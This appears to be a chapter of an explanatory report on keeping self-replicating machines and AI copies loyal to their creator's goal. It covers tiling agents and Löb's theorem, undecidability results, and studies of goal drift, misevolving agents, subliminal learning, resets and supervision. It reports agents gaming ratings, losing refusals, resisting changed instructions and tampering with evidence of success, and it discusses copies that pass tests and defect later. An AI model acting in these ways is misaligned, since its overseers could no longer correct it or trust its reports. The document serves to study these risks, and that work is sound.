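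Forethought proposes storing copies of the data at many distant sites and replacing any copy as soon as it is lost or damaged. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any given day, and the others replace it within a day, the chance of losing all five at once is only about 0.04% over a billion years. The loss of a whole copy also tends to be obvious, whereas a single altered bit might not matter for centuries. Storing copies this way suits an institution on Earth better than a lone probe, which carries all its copies in one hull. Distance also doesn't protect against a bug in the copying software if every site runs the same software.

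Tampering is a worse problem than random errors because somebody who alters a file can also replace an ordinary checksum, and somebody who controls seven of the 13 versions controls the vote. The creator can add a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. This stops outsiders from passing off a forged goal as the creator's. But like error correction, it relies on the parent trying to copy the goal, since a disloyal parent can build a child that never checks signatures.

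Faults in the machinery that reads the file can pass from parent to child, just as a bent arm can. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky asking whether replicators could suffer from something like prion diseases, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold without any change in the DNA.

A goal could be copied without error and still be misread. Suppose a fault makes a machine skip every exception in its instructions, and the machine builds its child's reading circuits to match its own. The child's file passes every checksum, but the child ignores the exceptions too. The parent could catch this only by testing the child's behaviour against stored answers, and the same fault might make the parent misread those answers.

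Finally, error correction can't detect a change that results from correct processing. A copy told to preserve a library may learn new facts and conclude, without any bit having flipped, that the books matter less than the readers. If the machine performs the reasoning on 13 sets of hardware, all 13 reach the same conclusion, and the machine then stores the new goal as reliably as it stored the old one. Forethought expects error correction to nearly eliminate low-level copying errors, but acknowledges that AI systems with different experiences would still vary.

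*To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) describes Ellery's design for self-replicating machines on the Moon. The design uses error-correcting codes to prevent the machines from evolving and fixes the weights of their neural networks to prevent them from learning as they work.

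## Proving that a successor will keep the goal

A machine that builds an improved successor has to judge whether the new design will pursue the old goal. It can't check this by comparing files, because it made the successor different on purpose. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost every advanced goal-seeking system will protect its goal from change unless its designers prevent it, which is a well-known reason to expect the machine to take care over this judgment.

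Suppose a machine wants to preserve a library, and can build either a successor with the same goal or one that wants to burn books. More books would survive with the first, so building it better serves the machine's present goal. To make this choice, the machine only has to want something and foresee that its successor's goal will affect the outcome. It doesn't need loyalty or a rule about successors. The same reasoning works for nearly any goal, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists keeping one's final goal among the commonly suggested *convergent* goals, which help an agent achieve a very wide range of other goals.

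Omohundro considered it hopeless to forbid machines from improving themselves. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he suggested that a machine with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might build another machine to run the changed code.

He also described three exceptions. A machine might have a goal that refers to the goal stored inside it, or it might delete parts of its goal to save memory. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. A machine might give itself a desire for revenge and show its rivals the change, so that they believe it will retaliate even if doing so would badly harm it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor machine might accept payment for changing its goal, and a defeated one might give up part of its goal to avoid destruction.

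The exceptions that Omohundro calls odd cases arise from poverty and threats, which are more likely to affect a lineage of millions of machines than a single chess robot. A change of goal may also outlast its cause. A desire for revenge deters rivals only if the machine can't easily remove it, so the machine's descendants may inherit the desire long after the rivals have gone.

### Which agents keep their goals

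In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it fails for some kinds of agent. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the goal or policy (the rule for choosing actions) it will have at the next step. The model is about self-modification, but it also applies to successors because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, the future self of an agent that is part of the world is just another part of its environment.

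Whether an agent changes its goal depends on which goal it uses to score the future, and on whether it foresees that a changed version will act differently. Suppose a machine expects to save 90 of 100 books. It could install a new goal that gives the top score of 100 whatever happens, but then it would stop working and save none.

| Agent | How it scores the future | Score if it keeps the goal | Score if it changes the goal |
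|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 90 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 90 | 90 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how the changed version will act | 90 | 0 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. The hedonistic agent changes its goal, and in the worst case its only aim is then to survive and keep its perfect score. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward at every step, can produce such an agent. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may ruin itself by accident.

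The result for realistic agents covers any number of generations. The first agent gives every possible observation some probability, so a successor that would respond badly to even one of them gets a lower score than one that wouldn't. The agent therefore picks a successor that acts as well as possible by the original goal. That successor chooses the next one by the same standard, and so on. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent will not change its goal if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and proved that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

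The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best option, that it knows what each modification will do, and that its modifications do not affect how its goal scores outcomes or what it believes about the world. It covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might behave badly if an intruder put it in a different situation. It also does not prevent an agent that keeps its goal from tampering with the evidence of success. For example, a chess machine whose goal is still to win might alter the program that reports who won.

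The theorem also does not guarantee that the original goal is a good one. As Soares and colleagues argued, a realistic agent resists correction, so by default it will not build corrigible successors. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose goal is supposed to change as it learns may even modify itself to stop learning.

### Trusting a successor whose choices are unknown

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the agent knows what each modification will do. An agent builds a better successor to find solutions that the agent can't find itself. If it could predict every move of a better chess player, it could play those moves itself and wouldn't need the player. The agent therefore has to trust its successor based on general facts, such as how the successor reasons and what its goals are. Researchers call this the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

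Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this problem in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A *tiling* agent approves building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Their simplest agent takes an action only if its proof system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules, proves that the action is safe for the library. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It can't list the successor's future actions, but it can establish that *T* will have proved each of them safe. To conclude that they are safe, it must also establish that whatever *T* proves is true.

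Although the parent already relies on *T* for all its own decisions, that step requires *T* to prove that its own proofs are reliable, because the parent reasons inside *T*. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any statement *S*, whenever *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", it also proves *S* itself (*Löb's theorem*).

The proof uses a sentence *L*, defined as "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*". *L* refers to itself, and logicians can construct such sentences with a technique Kurt Gödel developed.

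1. Suppose that *T* proves *L*. *T* can check that proof, so it also proves that *T* proves *L*. Together these give a proof of *S*.
2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*".
3. By assumption, *T* also proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*". Joining this to step 2 gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*", which is *L*.
4. So *T* proves *L*, and by step 1 it proves *S*.

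Let *S* be "burning the library is safe for the library". If *T* trusts its own proofs about safety, it proves *S*, and the machine may burn the library. A consistent machine therefore can't have this trust, so its rule prevents it from building even an exact copy that will act out of its sight. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*. It doesn't arise when the parent checks a particular proof itself, because the parent then relies on that proof rather than on a general assumption that *T*'s proofs are correct.

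### Three generations of weakening trust

A proof system can't prove that all its own theorems are true, but it can prove this about a weaker system. Let *A* be ordinary arithmetic. Let *B* be *A* plus the axiom that whatever *A* proves is true, and let *C* be *B* plus the axiom that whatever *B* proves is true.

| Machine | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | *C* | One that uses *B* |
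| Second | *B* | One that uses *A* |
| Third | *A* | None, unless it uses a system weaker than *A* |

The first machine can approve the second because the second acts only on proofs in *B*, and *C* contains the axiom that those proofs are reliable. The second approves the third in the same way. The third may be perfectly loyal, but it has no such axiom, so it can't approve a successor as strong as itself.

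Giving the first machine more of these added axioms allows more generations, but still only a finite number. A programme of a thousand generations, as Barlow imagined, would need a first machine with 999 of them. Each generation can also prove less than its parent. For example, the second machine can prove that ordinary arithmetic never leads to a contradiction, but the third can't. A descendant may therefore have to refuse a safe action that its parent would have approved.

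The parent could let its successor think but not act, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Nik Weaver, 2013) proposes. The successor hands its conclusions to the parent, so the parent has to accept only particular judgements and never gives the successor general permission to act. This works for an adviser in the same building, but it would be of little use for a probe that has to act years before its parent could reply.

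### Ways round the obstacle

Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which each machine in an endless series can justify activating the next without the machines' proof systems falling below a set strength. One construction, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the series of ever-weaker proof systems with an unspecified number.

Each machine must prove that nothing will go wrong for the next *k* steps, where *k* can be any whole number. When a successor proves a claim about *k*, its parent may assume only that the claim is true of *k* − 1. The successor's proof therefore guarantees *k* − 1 safe steps, and the parent's own step brings the total to *k*. The argument works for any *k*, so every generation can use the same proof system. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the parent never assumes that the successor's claim holds for *k* itself.

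This suits a goal such as "the library never burns", which a machine can satisfy one step at a time, but is less suited to "finish the catalogue eventually". Since *k* could be zero, a machine can't justify leaving the last page to its successor even when that would be sensible. The agents also need proof before they act, which is seldom possible in real surroundings. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their method only crudely to uncertain surroundings, and left open how a self-modifying machine that reasons with probabilities should decide.

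Reasoning with probabilities may make the problem easier. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues described *probabilistic reflection*, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

Suppose a system has exact access to its own probabilities, and consider the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the system gives it a probability below one half, the sentence is true, so the system should give it a probability of one. If the system gives it one half or more, the sentence is false, so the probability should be zero. Either way the system contradicts itself. Christiano and colleagues avoid this by giving the system access to its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, but not exactly. It can then give the sentence a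 probability of one half without being able to determine whether that probability is slightly lower. This makes self-trust possible with a vanishingly small uncertainty, but no real computer could run such a system.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a method that gives probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. A computer can run it, at least in principle, and it revises the probabilities as it computes. They work like prices in a betting market, and no betting strategy that is reasonably quick to compute can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. In the long run, the system also learns to trust its later probabilities, which are usually better than its present ones.

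Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that its early beliefs can be almost anything, so a parent might have to approve its first successor while the parent's own beliefs are still arbitrary. Logical induction also produces beliefs rather than decisions, and an earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to add a suitable decision rule did not lead to a tiling theorem.

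Demski and colleagues study when an agent has no incentive to modify its later self. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they take the action they would have committed to before learning what situation they are in. This removes one common reason for self-modification. A machine that makes a new decision in each situation may have reason to replace itself with one that carries out threats even when doing so is against its interests, as in Shulman's example. An updateless machine would already carry out such a threat if it were worthwhile to commit to it in advance, so it doesn't need the replacement.

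In the simplest version, the machine chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. It then has no reason to prefer modifying itself if the world responds only to its actions, not to its code. This is easy to prove but reveals little about trusting a successor, because the machine leaves no decisions for later.

In a harder version, the machine makes each decision separately. It knows the rule its later self will use but not the action that will result, as the Vingean principle requires. The machine still never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the proof needs strong assumptions. One is that the machine correctly estimates how good its later choice will be, or at least doesn't underestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

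Another assumption is that each modification changes only one later decision and can't force a further modification. That rules out a self-replicating machine, whose successors have to build their own successors. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this assumption considerably but not to remove it. A machine can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any time most of the consequences are still to come.

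Other researchers change the logic instead. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. These logics could describe a machine that reasons about itself without contradiction, but a parent would still need to show that a particular successor has the right goal.

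### No test works for every program

A creator who gives up on having each machine trust the next cannot instead rely on one inspection program to report correctly whether each possible design is loyal. Such a program would make it possible to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

For any program *P*, it is possible to build a machine that serves its creator faithfully while running *P* in the background, but attacks its creator if *P* ever stops. The machine is disloyal exactly when *P* stops. An inspector that could always tell whether such a machine was loyal could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

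Rice's theorem of 1953 generalises this argument to every property of what a program does, such as loyalty, except those that all programs have or none has. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's description. An inspector can easily determine whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, to use an example from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026).

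*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to comparing an agent with a proposed modification of it. It uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. Such a program could contain a copy of the inspector, run it on itself, and do the opposite of what the inspector predicted.

These theorems assume unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so an inspector could in principle examine them all, but a machine with a trillion bits of memory has two to the power of a trillion states. Limiting how long the successor runs in the test is more practical. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* avoids Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle by judging a successor only on its behaviour in a simulation of fixed length. That test always gives an answer, but it would pass a successor that turns on its creator one step after the simulation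 ends.

### Designs that are easy to check

Rice's theorem rules out an inspector that judges every program correctly, but it allows one that leaves some programs undecided. A creator can work within this limit because it doesn't have to judge every program. It can approve only the designs it can prove loyal and reject the rest, including some loyal ones.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue for building systems from a finite set of operations that have been proved aligned. These operations can be combined into infinitely many systems that are also provably aligned. Loyalty then comes from the architecture, so nobody has to check for it after the machine is built.

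The method works only if safe operations stay safe in combination, which is harder to guarantee in the physical world than in a computer. Unlocking a library door at night may be harmless, and so may switching off the alarm, but doing both could let a burglar in undetected. The designer therefore has to prove that the whole system is safe, as well as its parts.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. A creator who wants permanent service could accept this if each machine finished its work and handed over to the next. But the series of machines would never reach a final state, so it would lack the property that makes each machine easy to check, and the handover would need its own proof.

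Requiring a proof excludes some loyal successors. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent proof system rich enough for the task leaves some truths unproved. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* therefore concludes that a machine may be safe even if nobody working in such a system can prove it. A stronger system might supply the proof, but the parent would first need a reason to trust that system.

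Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will help it achieve its present goal. According to *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), Schmidhuber accepted that the machine would ignore a useful improvement if it could not prove the benefit. A probe built this way might reject a better method of finding metal because it had learned the method from experience and could not prove that it would help. The rule excludes most of what machines now learn from experience, a much larger loss than the few truths that Gödel's theorem shows to be unprovable.

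### From a proof to a trained network

The agents in these theorems have an explicit goal and a known rule for choosing actions by it, but a trained neural network has neither. The theorem about realistic agents applies to such a network only if the network evaluates the future by its present goal and foresees how its successor will act. The theorem doesn't show whether a given network meets these conditions. Training may also have given the network a goal slightly different from the one its creator intended, and a realistic agent would preserve that goal just as carefully.

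A creator could try to prove directly that a successor's network will keep the goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that the difficulty depends on the architecture. In a feed-forward network, signals pass once from input to output, and deciding whether the network has a given alignment property for all its inputs is *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as such networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. Checking every input separately is impractical even for a network with 300 on-off inputs, because they have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, as Rice's theorem would suggest.

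These are worst cases, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easier to check. A creator might prove that a small network never sends a steering command above a certain limit. Proving that a large network is loyal would be much harder, because someone would first have to define loyalty in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Those inputs may not show whether a report is true, since a false report of a fire can look the same to the network as a real one.

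The theorems are still useful for choosing what to test. A hedonistic agent and a realistic one may behave identically until they get the chance to change their goals, so a tester should offer them that chance in a simulation. A good result would be evidence about the situations tested, but it wouldn't provide the theorem's guarantee for all later generations. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are still far from being a source of significant practical advice.

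Proof is more practical for the ordinary software around a network. A creator might prove that the program controlling a factory starts a new machine only after receiving a permit with a valid signature. The proof would hold even if the network were disloyal, as long as the network could not rewrite the program or build a factory that doesn't use it.

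## Letting the copy learn, and resetting it when its goal drifts

A creator can control what a copy does on its first day more easily than what it does after ten years of work. By then the copy has learned things its creator never knew, and its aims may have changed. *Goal drift* is a change in an agent's goals that its creator did not intend, and error correction can't prevent it.

How easily learning changes the copy's goal depends on where the goal is stored. If it is in a separate file that nothing else alters, the copy can learn without changing it. Forethought thinks such a design may be possible, but notes that humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and patterns of thought. For example, a librarian's devotion to books includes a sense of which ones matter and a distrust of open windows. These are also part of knowing how to run a library, so the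 devotion can change as the librarian learns from experience.

People's values also change when they are hungry, grow older or want to fit in. Forethought suspects that these shifts helped our ancestors reproduce, and that the designers of a new AI system could reduce or remove them. An emulation would have them unless somebody edited them out. But learning new facts and hearing new arguments also change people's values, and a useful copy has to do both.

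### When the words in a goal change meaning

Even a goal stored in its own file has to refer to something. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep as many books as possible, and the only books it knows about are made of paper. It then learns to scan them. The goal doesn't settle whether burning a book after scanning it counts as losing the book, because its author never had to distinguish a book from its text. Two copies with identical goal files may therefore act differently, with one guarding the shelves and the other clearing them to make room for computers.

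In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is its account of what kinds of things exist, and its goal may assign value to arrangements of those things. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. One approach de Blanc discussed was to match the states of the new model with the states of the old one that behave most like them. That works when close equivalents exist, though it doesn't settle the case of the scan, which behaves like a book for a reader but not for a bookbinder.

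A copy that decides to count scans as books may simply understand its creator better. Forethought suggests several signs that a copy has drifted rather than learned. The copy may now want something that plainly contradicts a clearly stated goal. An earlier version of the copy, given a short and accurate summary of the new reasoning, may be sure that the reasoning breaks a rule that should never be broken. Or the copy's conclusion may depend on the order in which it heard the arguments, which the copy itself would consider irrelevant.

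### A goal that was wrong from the start

A copy can seem to drift even when its goal hasn't changed. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that produced much the same behavior as the intended one during training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a simple computer game, in which an agent moved through a maze of keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had more chests than keys, so an agent that pursued keys did about as well as one that pursued chests. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

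Restoring an earlier version of this agent would not help, since that version also pursued keys. The creator has to find the fault before saving the version it intends to trust. It can test the copy in situations where the goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, such as a maze with spare keys, but the right substitutes are difficult to think of.

### Agents that revise themselves

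In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied language-model agents that improve themselves through their work. Some agents retrained their own weights, while others kept their weights unchanged and added to their memory, created or downloaded tools, or reorganised the steps of their work.

One agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With those notes in view, its refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Another agent spent 20 rounds reorganising its workflow to do better on programming problems, and settled on writing three answers and combining them. The combining step in this seemingly harmless workflow could favour the most detailed answer, which may also be the most harmful one when the request is harmful.

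| What the agent revised | Result on harmful requests | Before | After | After a corrective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Instructing the first agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules helped only partly, as did instructing the second to consider safety when combining answers. Models that retrained themselves on coding problems they had written also gradually became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the retraining.

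Refusing harmful requests is different from loyalty, since an agent that refuses less often may be more obedient. A simulated customer-service agent is closer to the creator's problem. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began acting on the rule that refunds bring high ratings, and its safety collapsed. It was pursuing ratings instead of the company's interests, much as the agent in the earlier example pursued keys instead of chests.

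Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models a memory of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in about 72% of test cases, and they never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often such memories arise in practice.

In the memory and workflow experiments, the models' weights never changed, so erasing the notes would bring back the agent that refused 99.4% of harmful requests. It would also delete everything useful in the notes. An agent that has retrained its weights can be restored only if someone kept the old ones.

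### Drift under pressure and drift by inheritance

A copy may also drift because other people keep urging it to do something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news stories and client messages supporting the opposite goal, without ordering it to change.

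The researchers scored drift from 0, where the model invested as it did without the pressure, to 1, where it drifted completely. Models simply told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that the assigned goal was the model's only goal removed most of the drift.

In a harder version, the models were told to pursue profit for a while so that they could cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini failed to return properly to the original goal after only 16 simulated quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

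To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and the models mostly drifted less. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the models' own replies with random text. The more of these replies a model saw, the more it drifted. This suggests that the models were imitating their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

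If agents imitate the records they are shown, a copy with the right goal might start to drift after reading the record of a predecessor that had drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models released in 2025. On their own, the newer models stuck to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 quarters. They then took over from an older model that had drifted, and were shown its record along with the unchanged original instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the fund experiments. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

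A copy with perfect weights and instructions can therefore still inherit drift from its parent's working record. The creator might pass on what the parent discovered but withhold the record of how it behaved. However, both experiments tested goals given to the models as written instructions, not goals acquired in training. They measured how well an agent keeps to an instruction over a few dozen steps, which is only part of loyalty.

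Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the creator changes the goal. After the models had sought profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. They had not drifted from their original goal, but a creator who wants obedience to its current instructions would call them disloyal. Making a copy more resistant to drift can therefore make it harder to correct.

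### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A parent could also pass on its drift by training a successor on its own work. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a "student" model on the sequences. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They found no such effect when teacher and student had different base models, but copies in a lineage will often have the same one.

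*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same introductory text in training and testing. In one case, an untrained student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the introduction used in training, but only 12.9% without an introduction.

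The finding may not apply to every model. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues could study only openly available ones. A fondness for wolves is also very different from disloyalty. A creator still has reason to test a successor's behaviour as well as inspect its training data, because the data in these experiments looked harmless.

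### Is drift inevitable without outside help?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, receive no outside correction and stay safe. Their argument starts from a theorem of information theory. Let *G* be the standard of safe behaviour and *S*ₜ the state of the whole system after *t* rounds of self-training. If each state depends only on the previous one, then

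*I*(*G*; *S*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*G*; *S*ₜ),

where *I* measures how much information the state contains about the standard. An isolated system therefore can't gain information about what its creators wanted.

The copy may lose some behaviours because it trains on a limited sample of its own output. If one output in 10,000 shows a particular kind of caution, and each round of training uses 10,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that a round includes no example of that caution and so does nothing to maintain it. Wang and colleagues assume that such behaviour tends to fade, much as unused facts did in Hintze's self-copying models.

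But the theorem also allows the information to stay the same. A system that keeps an exact copy of its original weights loses none of that information, even in complete isolation. The conclusion applies to systems that keep training on their own output without checking such a copy, so it doesn't rule out lasting loyalty in general.

The experiments are also limited. In one system, small agents trained for 20 rounds on material they generated themselves. Their responses to attempts to break their safeguards rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point harmfulness scale, so they were already easy to corrupt at the start. They also became less truthful. But the study doesn't compare them with similar agents that received outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

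Wang and colleagues also describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where agents invented a religion and applauded calls to break free of human control. The researchers treat it as a closed society, but according to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), people can post there through AI assistants, so some of this behaviour may have come from humans.

Wang and colleagues suggest periodically comparing the agents with the original model and returning them to a safe saved state if they have changed too much, but they did not test this. A *reset* replaces a running copy with an earlier saved state that has passed its tests. A copy cut off from its creator can still carry such a state.

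### Copies that don't live long enough to drift

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed an extreme use of resets. The creator saves an emulation and tests copies of it thoroughly, by questioning them, putting them in staged situations and observing their software. Once their loyalties are clear, the creator makes as many working copies as needed from the same saved state. Each works for a short time before the creator deletes it and starts another. A government could staff its entire bureaucracy with such copies, none of which would serve long enough for their values to change.

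If a job requires more knowledge than a copy can gain in one short life, the creator can let a copy study, save it again, and use copies of the new version for the remaining work. But because the new version has learned something, the tests on the old one no longer guarantee the new one's loyalty.

The scheme also needs copies that accept deletion, so their goal can't be "that I survive". Shulman calls a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a *superorganism*. He thinks suitable people exist. A soldier who would die for her country might do so repeatedly if other copies could carry on her life, and over a third of philosophers in one survey leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt exactly elsewhere. But Forethought warns that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and the same may be true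 of some AI systems.

The economist Robin Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills. If the creator instead relies on a single version, it may do every job worse than a specialist would. Hanson also doubts that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind. As its parts adapt to local conditions, their values may diverge, and finding the differences could take a lot of resources. He adds that evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might make them less mentally agile.

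Hanson's doubt about separating values matters less for copies that live only an hour, because they have little time to diverge wherever their values are stored. His objection about merging is harder to answer, because ending the copies that soon prevents drift by discarding what they learn.

He also argues that ordinary property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the cooperation Shulman wants. Before it is copied, an emulation could agree on what resources each copy will receive and when that copy's life will end. This might work well in a city with courts, but it wouldn't keep a copy loyal when nobody is watching, because someone has to detect violations and enforce the contract.

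### Judges, votes and supervisors

Forethought combines resets with other safeguards so that some copies can keep learning. Copies in routine jobs are often reset to a thoroughly tested state. When a new or important question arises, the institution starts a fresh run of the stored interpreter and tells it only what it needs to know.

Majority votes protect against random drift. If each of nine copies has an independent 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least five have is about one in 30,000. But if the same persuasive argument reaches all nine, they may all change together, and the risk is still 5%. Forethought suggests giving the copies slightly different backgrounds, which makes a shared mistake less likely but can't rule it out.

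Supervision can catch drift that the copies share, because the supervisors have not had the same experiences. A supervisor that has learned less than the working copy can't evaluate everything the copy does, but may be able to stop it from doing anything catastrophic. A supervisor that studies the copy's reasoning too closely may find it convincing and drift too. Forethought therefore proposes monitoring selected parts of the copy's internal activity for signs of a changed goal, without following the argument that led to the change. That requires much better tools for interpreting AI systems, and Forethought is quite uncertain whether they will be good enough.

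The institution can also retest copies after they learn something important. If a few testers suspect that a copy has persuaded the others, they can raise the alarm, and the institution can reset both the copy and its testers.

### A researcher who needs ten years

Suppose the machine in charge of a library makes a copy of itself to become an expert on the decay of old paper, which takes ten years. Frequent resets to the original state would erase the copy's expertise. The machine can instead save the copy's state every month and test it for goal drift.

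Suppose the researcher has a 1% chance of drifting in any month. Without tests, it has about a 70% chance of drifting within ten years. If the tests catch 90% of cases and the creator restores the version from a month earlier each time, the chance of ending up with a disloyal expert falls to about 11%. This assumes that if one test misses the drift, all later tests miss it too. If each later test has an independent 90% chance of catching it, the risk falls to about 0.1%. In that case, the creator must keep many old versions, because the drift may have begun months before a test detected it.

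Restoring a month-old version of the researcher helps only if the drift was accidental. Suppose the researcher discovers that moisture from readers' breath is ruining the books, and concludes that the library should close to the public. The restored version will see the same evidence and probably reach the same conclusion. The creator could ask a fresh interpreter, but the interpreter would have to rely on the researcher's account of ten years' work. Having a second researcher write the case for staying open would help.

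Voting is possible, but it would take several researchers ten years each. They would also read much the same literature, so their mistakes would not be fully independent.

Supervision fits this case better. Forethought suggests requiring every new insight or design to be approved by copies that spend much less time on the subject. A supervisor can refuse a request to burn half the collection without understanding the chemistry. But it may not know whether a new preservative will destroy the paper in fifty years, so a disloyal expert could still do serious harm in its own field.

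Once the researcher has finished learning and passed its tests, the creator can return to Shulman's scheme, saving the researcher and making short-lived copies of it for individual problems. Forethought also proposes experiments to find the smallest change that would give a trusted system a particular skill. Later experts might then need far less than ten years of learning, and the creator would have less to check.

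### Situations that nobody can simulate

All these safeguards depend on testing, and testers can't create every situation in advance. To find out how a copy will behave after ten more years of experience, they may have to simulate those years, along with everyone it would meet. A disloyal copy could also behave well until it met a situation that is easy to recognise but hard to fake, such as the arrival of a solution to a problem that nobody had been able to solve.

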